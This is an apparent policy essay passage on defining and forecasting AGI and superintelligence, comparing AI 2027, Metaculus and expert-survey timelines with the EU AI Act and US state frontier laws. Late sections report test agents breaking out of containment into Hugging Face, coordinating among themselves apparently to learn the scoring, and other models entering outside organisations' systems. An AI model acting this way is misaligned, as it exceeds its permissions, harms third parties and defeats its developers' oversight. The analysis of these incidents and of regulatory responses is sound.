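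Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used psychological model of human mental abilities based on which test results tend to rise and fall together across many people. They derive ten domains from the theory and divide each into narrower skills with their own tests. Each domain is worth 10 points, and the total is the AGI score.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
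|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The individual rows are more useful than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but could not remember in one conversation what it had learned in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% could still be severely limited if the missing 10% were long-term memory. They also describe how developers work around such gaps, for example by giving a model a very long text to consult in place of a memory. The Provider Adapter does something similar within a single game.

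The equal weights are arbitrary, because nobody has shown that a point for speed is worth as much as a point for reasoning, and different weights would change the total. The choice of theory is also open to question, because its categories describe how abilities vary among people. Someone who excels at mathematics can usually remember what happened yesterday, while GPT-5 could not, so a theory of human abilities may leave out distinctions that matter in machines.

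A harder problem is whether any set of tests can establish general intelligence. Walsh doubts there will ever be a single test, because the intelligence is supposed to be general. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who claim AGI has arrived confuse benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Marcus can hold this view and still support the scale, because a poor score in a basic ability is good evidence that a system is *not* AGI, even if a perfect score would not prove that it is.

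In the public dispute, people mostly relied on ARC-AGI-3 and Marcus's list instead of this scale. GPT-5 was more than a year old when Astra appeared, and Astra would probably score higher on new problems. Astra may still be weak at long-term memory, since Forrester observes that what it learned in the games "dies with the run".

A legislator could not use the total to judge how dangerous a system is, because harm can come from a single skill, as LawAI warned in its review. Hendrycks and colleagues partly recognise this by separately defining AI that could wage cyberwar, create a pandemic or carry out AI research entirely by itself.

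### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that better measurement would not help. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no particular level of ability will have sudden effects on the world when a system reaches it. Anyone who saw the first atomic explosion knew that the bomb project had succeeded, they say, but no comparable event would show that AGI had been achieved.

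They argue that the economic effects of AI depend on how quickly people adopt it. Firms have to reorganise their work, train staff and find out where a system fails, and regulators have to decide what to allow. Factory owners, for example, gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around many small motors. Similarly, an AI system that can do an accountant's work will not replace accountants on the day it is released.

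Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A model may be able to run a bank, but it has no power over one until somebody gives it access to the accounts. Its effects therefore depend on decisions people make after building it, so a government could not use the arrival of AGI to decide when to act.

The Astra episode supports much of this. Brockman and ARC Prize looked at the same results and disagreed about whether they showed AGI. Brockman was not sure which model counted as AGI, and wrote that people might choose "this model, the last one, or the next one". That uncertainty is reasonable in a historical judgement, but applying a law that took effect at AGI would require identifying the model.

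Investors did not react as if the economy had changed either. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that the clearest sign of such a change would be in real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. As a rule of thumb, each additional percentage point of economic growth should raise them by about one point, so growth of 10% would be very easy to see in them. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added little. Halperin also cited two MIT economists who found that yields on long-term US government bonds have, on average, fallen slightly around major model releases.

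Halperin and two co-authors argued in 2023 that an expected catastrophe would also raise real interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. Low rates therefore suggest that investors expect neither enormous growth nor extinction soon. But investors can be wrong, and they have no special access to what happens inside AI companies.

### AI that matters before anyone adopts it

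Advocates who fear superintelligence focus on that last limitation in their reply. They accept that hospitals and banks take years to adopt new technology, but they worry about what a company does with a model before selling it. If a laboratory used copies of its model to build a far more capable successor, as MIRI fears, that work would not appear in adoption statistics.

Astra provides some evidence for this view. OpenAI told reporters that it was its first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising the training. Supervising training is far from doing all the research, but it is part of the work, and it didn't require any customer to adopt anything. The July break-in at Hugging Face also happened during testing. Live Science reports that OpenAI later abandoned its planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, but cancelling a release doesn't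 by itself stop the company from using the model internally.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that laboratories have their own bottlenecks, such as chip supply and the time experiments take, and that the distinction between capability and power applies there too. The models were able to break into Hugging Face only because OpenAI failed to contain them, and better containment would be a sensible response whether or not they were AGI. These points are a good argument against using AGI as the trigger for regulation, but a much weaker one against regulating what happens inside laboratories. An agent that breaks out of a test has gained power that nobody decided to give it, and slow adoption elsewhere offers no protection against this.

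OpenAI likewise slowed Astra's release because the model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, not because it might be AGI. No government required the delay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, points out that American review of models before release is voluntary and that the EU has no such check. A law that applied only to AGI would have left this decision to the company until somebody settled whether AGI had arrived.

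A law banning AGI would also give companies a reason to deny having built it. OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft had the opposite effect, because declaring AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Under a ban, OpenAI's lawyers could quote Altman, ARC Prize and Marcus in its defence. Legislators who wanted to use the term would therefore need an independent panel like the one in the 2025 contract, with a published test to apply.

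## Forecast dates for AGI and superintelligence as deadlines for law

Campaigners who want laws in place before anyone settles whether AGI has arrived often argue that lawmaking takes years, while the step from AGI to superintelligence might take only months because AI could by then be doing most AI research. They conclude that a parliament that waited for AGI before drafting rules on superintelligence would finish too late, so the rules have to exist before AGI does.

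The argument applies even to people who don't mind AGI and want to ban only superintelligence. If the gap between the two is shorter than the time it takes to legislate, they still need the ban in force before AGI arrives.

### The EU AI Act beside a fast and a slow forecast

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect a year later. The Commission could start enforcing them in August 2026, five years and three months after proposing the Act.

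A government that proposed a law in October 2026 and worked at the same pace could enforce it from January 2032. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, superintelligence arrives about four years earlier, in December 2027, if companies keep racing. That is nine months after AI overtakes the best programmers. The European Parliament took nearly that long to decide which of its committees would lead the work on the Commission's proposal.

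The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, got a much later date when it surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert expected AGI in 2050. The same law would have been in force for 18 years by then, and a parliament could propose it as late as 2044 and still have it in force by 2050.

However, the date of AGI and the length of the gap between AGI and superintelligence are separate questions. If AGI arrives in 2050 and superintelligence in 2051, a parliament that waits for AGI will still be too late. A later date only gives it more time to start legislating. At the European pace of lawmaking, any gap under five years is too short.

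Parliaments can move much faster in an emergency. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020. But officials had already drafted many of its provisions in case of a flu pandemic, and people could recognise the emergency without an agreed definition because hospitals were filling up. An AGI might exist inside a company for months before outsiders knew about it, and judging by the argument over GPT-6 Astra, they would probably then disagree about whether it was one.

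### The milestones in *AI 2027*

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the estimates behind the story's final year. They use four milestones, none of which is called AGI. For the forecast dates in the table, they assume that the first milestone arrives in March 2027, as in the story, and that the company gets no more computing power for training.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Median forecast (80% interval) | Speed-up of software research |
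|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | the coding work of the best programmers in AI research, 30 times faster | March 2027 | assumed | 5-fold |
| Superhuman AI researcher | the whole job of the best AI researcher, 30 times faster | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25-fold |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250-fold |
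| Artificial superintelligence | every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000-fold |

To meet the first milestone, the company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human researchers, using only 5% of its computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that these copies would code about 100 times faster than people, but that research as a whole would go only five times faster. People would still have to choose the experiments and wait for them to run.

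Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the later gaps by guessing how long people would need without AI, then dividing by the speed-up they expect from AI. They think people would take 19 years to get from the second milestone to the third. A 25-fold speed-up would cut that to nine months, and a 250-fold speed-up to four weeks. They expect the speed-up to grow along the way, and their median dates for the two milestones are four months apart.

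These figures are very uncertain. The 80% interval for the 19-year estimate is 2.3 to 380 years, and for the last step it is 2.4 to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Their estimates are a reason to take a gap of a few months seriously, but they can't show that a gap of ten years is unlikely.

The gap between AGI and superintelligence also depends on how each is defined. Kokotajlo and Lifland start counting from an AI that outdoes the best programmers. If AGI only has to match the median adult, as Genewein and colleagues propose, it could arrive well before that, which would make the gap longer. Superintelligence in *AI 2027* must exceed the best professional in each field by twice as much as that professional exceeds the median one. Genewein and colleagues require it to beat tens of thousands of coordinated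 experts, which could take longer still. Anyone who claims that the gap is a few months should therefore say which definitions they are using.

"Before AGI" may also be the wrong deadline, because in *AI 2027* the acceleration begins with a superhuman coder. Such a system might be unable to draft a contract or plan a clinical trial, so by most definitions it would not be an AGI. A legislator who found the forecast convincing would want rules in force before AI automates AI research, whether or not the system can do anything else. The British bill would make automated AI research a separate crime, which fits this forecast better than a law triggered only by AGI.

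### The revision of December 2025

Eight months after publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues replaced the model behind it. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), they extrapolate METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. They then guess what task length would correspond to automating all of a company's coding. With the median settings, the new model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, while the comparable version of the old model gave January 2027.

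Most of that five-year difference came from better modelling rather than new evidence about AI. The old model did not properly account for software research getting harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the first milestone, partly because of a bug, and left out the limited supply of chips for experiments. A legislator who had written March 2027 into a timetable would have had to change it because of mistakes in the model.

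Lifland and his co-authors adjust the model's results using their own judgement. Lifland's median date for full automation of coding was mid-2032, and he gave a 10% chance to its coming by mid-2027 and 10% to its coming after 2085. If a government started work on a law now and took as long as the EU did, the law would take effect about six months before his median date.

Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow full coding automation within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three years. So he no longer considers a gap of only months the most likely case. But the argument from timing still holds if the gap is shorter than the time it takes to legislate. On his figures, a legislature that waited for full coding automation and then took more than three years to act would probably be too late, although there is now a substantial chance that a quick one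 could wait.

### How far the date depends on the definition

On 26 July 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus showed a median date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first question requires a single system to pass a fairly easy conversation test and do well at school mathematics and an old video game, among other things. The second adds a much harder conversation test and a robot that can assemble a model car. The four years between the dates reflect the difference between the tests, although a reader who saw only the two names might mistake them for an estimate of how quickly AGI would become superintelligence.

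The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much stricter definition. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation where AI falls short could delay it for years. The date also depends on when most of the panel agree that AGI exists, which could be after it arrives.

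The 2050 median also assumes that the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. These answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the date with an even chance would be later. Superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-range questions, gave a median of 2047 under the same condition.

Surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, provide the clearest evidence that wording matters. In 2023 it asked some researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, and the median answer was 2047. It asked others when all human occupations would become fully automatable, and the median answer was 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, report that the same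 questions had produced medians of 2060 and 2164 a year earlier. A journal published the 2023 results in October 2025, without newer answers.

Sarma and colleagues say the 69-year difference arises because full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as ability. But the survey asked when occupations would become *automatable*, which is a question about ability. A machine that outperforms people at every possible task could presumably do every job, so the second date should not be much later than the first. More likely, people who pictured whole occupations thought of obstacles they had overlooked when picturing tasks. If so, a better definition would remove only part of the difference, and neither date is a solid basis for a law.

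The table compares these dates with January 2032, when a government could enforce a law that it proposed in October 2026 and passed at the EU's pace.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date | The law would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing ending of *AI 2027*, from Kokotajlo and Lifland | superintelligence | December 2027 | four years late |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | over three years late |
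| Lifland, from the AI Futures Project | full automation of coding | mid-2032 | about six months early |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "first general AI system" | October 2032 | nine months early |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | machines better at every task | 2047 | 15 years early |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050 | 18 years early |
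| AI Impacts, 2023 | all occupations automatable | 2116 | 84 years early |

A politician could cite expert opinion from this table to support almost any timetable. Harder definitions do not always get later dates. "Every possible task" sounds harder than every non-physical occupation, but researchers in 2023 gave it an earlier date than experts in 2026 gave AGI.

Some policy analysts avoid the problem by giving a range. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a 2025 report by RAND and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and says it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. It calls on the EU to commission an independent expert study, to be delivered within about six months, because "AGI may be near". That is a modest use of an uncertain date, since little would be lost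 if the study came years early.

### RAND's review and the wargames

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters often treat as one: an AI with a given ability exists, people widely use it, and it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, but their forecasts would imply different deadlines for law. A law about dangerous abilities should be ready by the first event, since a model that helps people design pathogens is dangerous even before anyone sells it. A government can watch the labour market before changing unemployment insurance, provided it has already built the administrative capacity to make the change.

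Definitions explain only part of the disagreement about dates. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. The review rates trends in computing power and investment, and the general shift towards earlier dates, as robust signals, but it gives specific dates a low rating. Nobody has a record of predicting AGI correctly, because it hasn't happened. The review cites an analysis of 95 earlier predictions in which those of experts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. Language models drafted most of the review and its four authors checked it, so it is a better guide to the literature than to the exact wording of a survey.

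RAND has also tested how officials might use such forecasts. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a wargame in which participants had to advise the US president on how to respond to two attempts to build AGI. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI.

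The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

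Sarma and colleagues say that the recommendations "varied dramatically" with the definition and the assumed lead time. Predd and colleagues use more measured language and don't report in their summary how many participants made each recommendation. The evidence also comes from a hypothetical scenario, and the participants knew that no American company had really called. Still, it illustrates how, if officials first discuss what AGI means during a crisis, the definition they happen to choose could determine whether they negotiate with China or race against it.

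In an essay on the exercises, Girven lists credible technical verification and the ability to act quickly among the needs that recurred across the six runs. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found that participants in another game of the series, about a robot insurgency, wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis. Both findings support preparing early, whether or not the government knows when AGI will arrive.

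### What happens when a date passes

A missed date can discredit the people who used it. The first milestone in *AI 2027* is dated March 2027, which is still five months away, but its authors no longer treat that date as their central estimate. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025. If nothing dramatic has happened by the end of 2027, opponents of regulation will be able to cite the title as a failed forecast.

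In fairness, *AI 2027* never presented 2027 as certain. Alexander's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Under the old model, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was already 2030. He said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that any single guess about the goal an AI would end up with is unlikely to be right, and he gave the story's version perhaps 10% or 20%. But many more people will remember the title than the probabilities. Its writers chose a vivid date to get attention, so they can't expect everyone to forget it when it passes.

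Forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022, as Astral Codex Ten notes, though the surge of AI propaganda he expected did not come. An influential 2020 model gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI, and updated versions give dates around 2030. People don't mock these forecasters for predicting dates that were too late, so the failed predictions the public remembers make early dates look less reliable than they have been.

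AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* assumes that neither governments nor companies deliberately slow development. If a law did slow it, AGI would arrive after the predicted date however good the forecast was, and critics could cite the missed date as proof that the law was unnecessary. Advocates would do better to state this assumption whenever they give the date.

### Racing, haste and delay

Campaigners use forecasts of when AGI will arrive to argue for a halt, but the same forecasts can persuade a government to race. A president who believes that AGI will arrive in 2028 and give its owner a lasting advantage has a reason to try to build it first. The wargame's participants split in roughly this way. Forecasts can also help to bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, an observation about chips that became a target for the whole industry because companies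 knew they would fall behind if they missed it.

Companies and governments were already racing before *AI 2027* appeared, as campaigners can point out, but a public deadline gives them a shared target date. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest a strategy that avoids setting a deadline. They want the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition without a strategic disaster, whatever course it takes, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace. Better protection against AI-enabled attacks would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2048, but it would do little to address fears of an AI that nobody can control.

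Deadlines can also produce bad laws. A rushed statute may impose costs that large companies can afford but start-ups can't, or prevent people from using AI for defence. It may also discourage research, and the discoveries lost as a result can't be counted. The British draft treats weak trading agents harshly, which is the kind of mistake drafters make when they try to block every route at once.

But waiting can also lead to hasty law. The participants who wanted to bypass normal procedures wanted this because they were already in a crisis. A parliament that spends three years on a law before AGI has more time to hear objections than one that spends three weeks on it afterwards. The risk of haste is therefore a poor reason to delay legislation, though it is a good reason to reject a particular bill.

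Distant dates have the opposite effect, because they let a government leave the subject to later governments. A minister who hears "2050" may conclude that nothing needs to happen for several elections. This misreads a median, because an expert whose median is 2050 could still assign a real probability to the next ten years. A minister deciding when to start needs to know those early probabilities, which the median does not show.

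### When uncertainty is a reason to act early

Advocates usually reply to these objections that uncertainty about dates is a reason to act early. If AGI might arrive in 2029 or in 2060, they argue, a government should prepare for the earlier date, because the only harm in preparing too early is the expense, while a late response could be disastrous.

An early start only helps for some dates, though. Suppose a parliament can propose a law in October 2026 or in October 2028, and needs five years and three months either way. The law would take effect in January 2032 or January 2034. If AGI arrives in 2029, both versions are late, although a half-finished bill might still be useful. If it arrives in 2050, both are in time. Starting two years sooner makes the difference only if AGI arrives between those two Januaries, so it is worthwhile when

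$$C < p \times H$$

where $C$ is the cost of having the law for two extra years, $p$ is the probability that AGI arrives in those two years, and $H$ is the harm that the law would prevent. If $p$ is 10%, the early start pays as long as the two extra years cost less than a tenth of that harm. Someone who accepts Metaculus's median of October 2032 should find 10% quite plausible. Someone who expects AGI around 2050 might put it at 2%, and would then support only a much cheaper law or one that prevents much more harm.

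If the harm is human extinction, almost any law passes this test, which is a reason to distrust it. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any level of precaution. The best safeguard is to count only the harm the law would prevent. A national ban that sends the same research abroad may prevent very little, however terrible superintelligence would be.

The reply is most convincing for measures that take years to build and cost little if AGI arrives late, such as hiring technical staff, developing tests and requiring companies to report what they are doing. A government would want these whichever forecast is right. An expiry date like the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill can limit the burden of stricter rules.

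Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is a much less convincing argument for a halt like the one in MIRI's treaty, because the losses from a halt would grow with every year that AGI would not have arrived anyway. MIRI can still defend the halt, but only by arguing that the danger is both likely and close to irreversible.

Uncertainty about what to regulate is a better reason to wait than uncertainty about timing. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law contained no rules for general-purpose models. If the EU had passed it within 18 months, the law would have had no specific rules for ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. Yet the early start helped, because legislators were still negotiating the bill and could add the missing rules. Enforcement followed three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, and a new proposal would probably have taken longer.

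Waiting also helps a government only if better information arrives in time, and the best-known measure may stop working before it shows a clear trend. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would soon be unable to keep measuring the trend his forecast relies on, because longer tasks are so expensive to build and test. By May 2026 METR was already describing measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

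Legislators could instead pass a law early and make its stricter duties depend on an event. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink long timelines when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. The second trigger would need careful wording, because writing code is only part of research and the companies hold most of the data needed to tell whether the threshold has been met. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers, since AI has already passed professional exams and many other tests that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy. But those milestones had no legal force, whereas a trigger in a statute passed beforehand would oblige the government to respond.

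## Rules that use neither term

Several governments have already passed laws whose triggers don't refer to AGI or superintelligence. The European Union has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and three American states have rules for "frontier models". Both categories depend mainly on training compute. The leading AI companies also have their own policies, which depend on specific dangerous abilities.

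The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, is likewise about general-purpose AI. It covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities, where the systems are general-purpose models. Researchers can test these existing models and collect evidence of harm, whereas a report on AGI would have had to start by guessing what an AGI would be like. Bengio also signed the petition against superintelligence, so the word's absence from the report doesn't mean he dismisses the worry.

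### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted in Wang, Selbst and colleagues, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, 2026). The model behind any well-known chatbot meets this definition, and most developers of such models only have to document them and respect copyright.

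Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an official online copy of the provision, places a model in this group if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It therefore compares models with other AI, not with people, and doesn't require a choice between the median adult and the top expert as the benchmark. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission accepts that the group may change as the state of the art advances.

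A model that can help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to in 2029, but by then it may be so far behind the best models that it no longer meets the definition. The Commission could keep it in the group by a separate decision. The drafters were presumably thinking of new dangers, which tend to appear in the best models first.

Testing for high-impact capabilities is hard, so the AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has them. A developer can contest the presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A developer that doesn't rebut it has to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, and can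 order a model off the European market. MIRI's draft treaty also bases a presumption on a compute threshold, but there the developer loses the right to train the model.

As the technology advances, the threshold would have to rise to keep covering only the most advanced models, but fall to keep capturing the same level of danger. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", which suggests raising it, but mentions "algorithmic improvements" as a reason, which suggests lowering it. In the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup>.

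There is a larger gap for unreleased models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. If a company built a superintelligence and kept it for its own research, the definition might never apply to it.

### Three American states

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. He objected that it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then convened a working group, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and a year later signed a milder law that still covers only the largest models. The legislators conceded his point in the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California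 SB 53 September 2025* (2025), where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need another law.

New York and Illinois have since adopted what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same "core regulatory template".

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
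|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | same | same |
| Extra duties | developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | same | same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Distinctive feature | yearly review of the definitions | a new office in the Department of Financial Services to run the law | yearly independent audit |
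| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |

All three laws are about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control" of its developer or user. Loss of control is therefore already a legal concept in California, and a legislator who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could still vote for such a law.

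The states don't specify which abilities make a model dangerous. Each large developer must set its own thresholds in a published "frontier AI framework" and follow it. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, a requirement that goes further than the EU's definition.

The revenue condition is harder to defend. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build a superintelligence and planned to sell nothing until it had done so. A company like that could raise billions of dollars and train an enormous model without ever earning $500 million in a year. It would have to report critical incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. New York's original law would have dealt with this better, because it defined large developers by compute. According to Morrison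 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, whereas the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day.

More importantly, the amendment removed a ban that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was in the version New York's legislature passed in 2025. The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, forbids large developers to build or run a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. A company that filed its statement, paid its share and published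 its framework could therefore lawfully build a superintelligence in New York.

Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies claim. Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer to check each year whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework. Wilson Sonsini says this is the first such requirement in an American state AI law. But because the auditor only checks compliance, a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass.

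Congress may copy the states' threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, uses it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The first version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand. She also wants to add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None of the three state laws has a separate rule on automated AI research, the development that worries MIRI most. Sarma and colleagues note that a single laboratory may be reluctant to share figures on such research while its competitors keep theirs secret,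 and a legal duty on all of them would largely remove that reason for reluctance.

### Capability thresholds in company policies

Companies set the details that the state laws leave open. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in each of several fields. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. The policy required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

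GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule this out, and confirmed it on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Anthropic uses two levels to rate how much a model could help with chemical and biological weapons. A model is at CB-1 if it could significantly help people with only a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 covers new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and help to better-resourced teams with expert support. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors",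 but judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

Both statements can be true, since a model could help experts with known weapons but be little use for new ones. But a lot depends on how Anthropic interprets words such as "significantly" and "novel", and Anthropic both wrote the definition and applied it. Capability thresholds are therefore vague in places, like definitions of AGI, but they are easier to test. Biologists can list the steps needed to make a weapon and measure how much a model helps with each, while nobody has a comparable list for "all cognitive tasks".

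However, Wang and colleagues argue that the relationship between a general-purpose model's test results and its performance at real tasks is often "quite tenuous". A model that does well in a written test might be little help in a laboratory, while one that does badly might do much better with tools the testers didn't provide.

### Danger before AGI

The main argument for these rules is that AI can become dangerous before it becomes AGI. One harmful skill is enough to make a system dangerous, and some skills develop much faster than others. A law that applied only to AGI would not protect people from a system that was excellent at hacking but bad at everyday tasks.

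Several incidents in 2026 support this. In August, METR published its investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. It found that about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's hacking test had been exchanging messages when they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

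Hardly anyone called these models AGI. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Two researchers had argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day already qualified, so under their definition AGI came before the danger. But a definition that loose would be useless for deciding when to act, because a rule based on it would have taken effect years before these incidents.

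The incidents show that models well short of AGI can do unauthorised harm, but they are weaker evidence about catastrophe and don't show how much worse the harm could get. Nobody is known to have died, and the companies regained control. A sceptic could reasonably treat the incidents as containment failures, like a leak from a chemical plant, and ask for better containment instead of laws about superintelligence.

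The events at Hugging Face are also a problem for people who want to regulate only the uses of AI. Wang and colleagues recommend this approach because a general-purpose model may write children's stories for one customer and screen job applicants for another, and the two uses carry different risks. They regard compute and model size as "poor proxies" for such harms, which is persuasive for discrimination in hiring, where compute is almost irrelevant. But the harm at Hugging Face occurred while OpenAI was testing its own agents, and no customer was using the model, so a rule about hiring or lending would not have applied. Wang and colleagues also want regulators to look at the whole chain of events that leads to a harm, which could cover a developer's testing.

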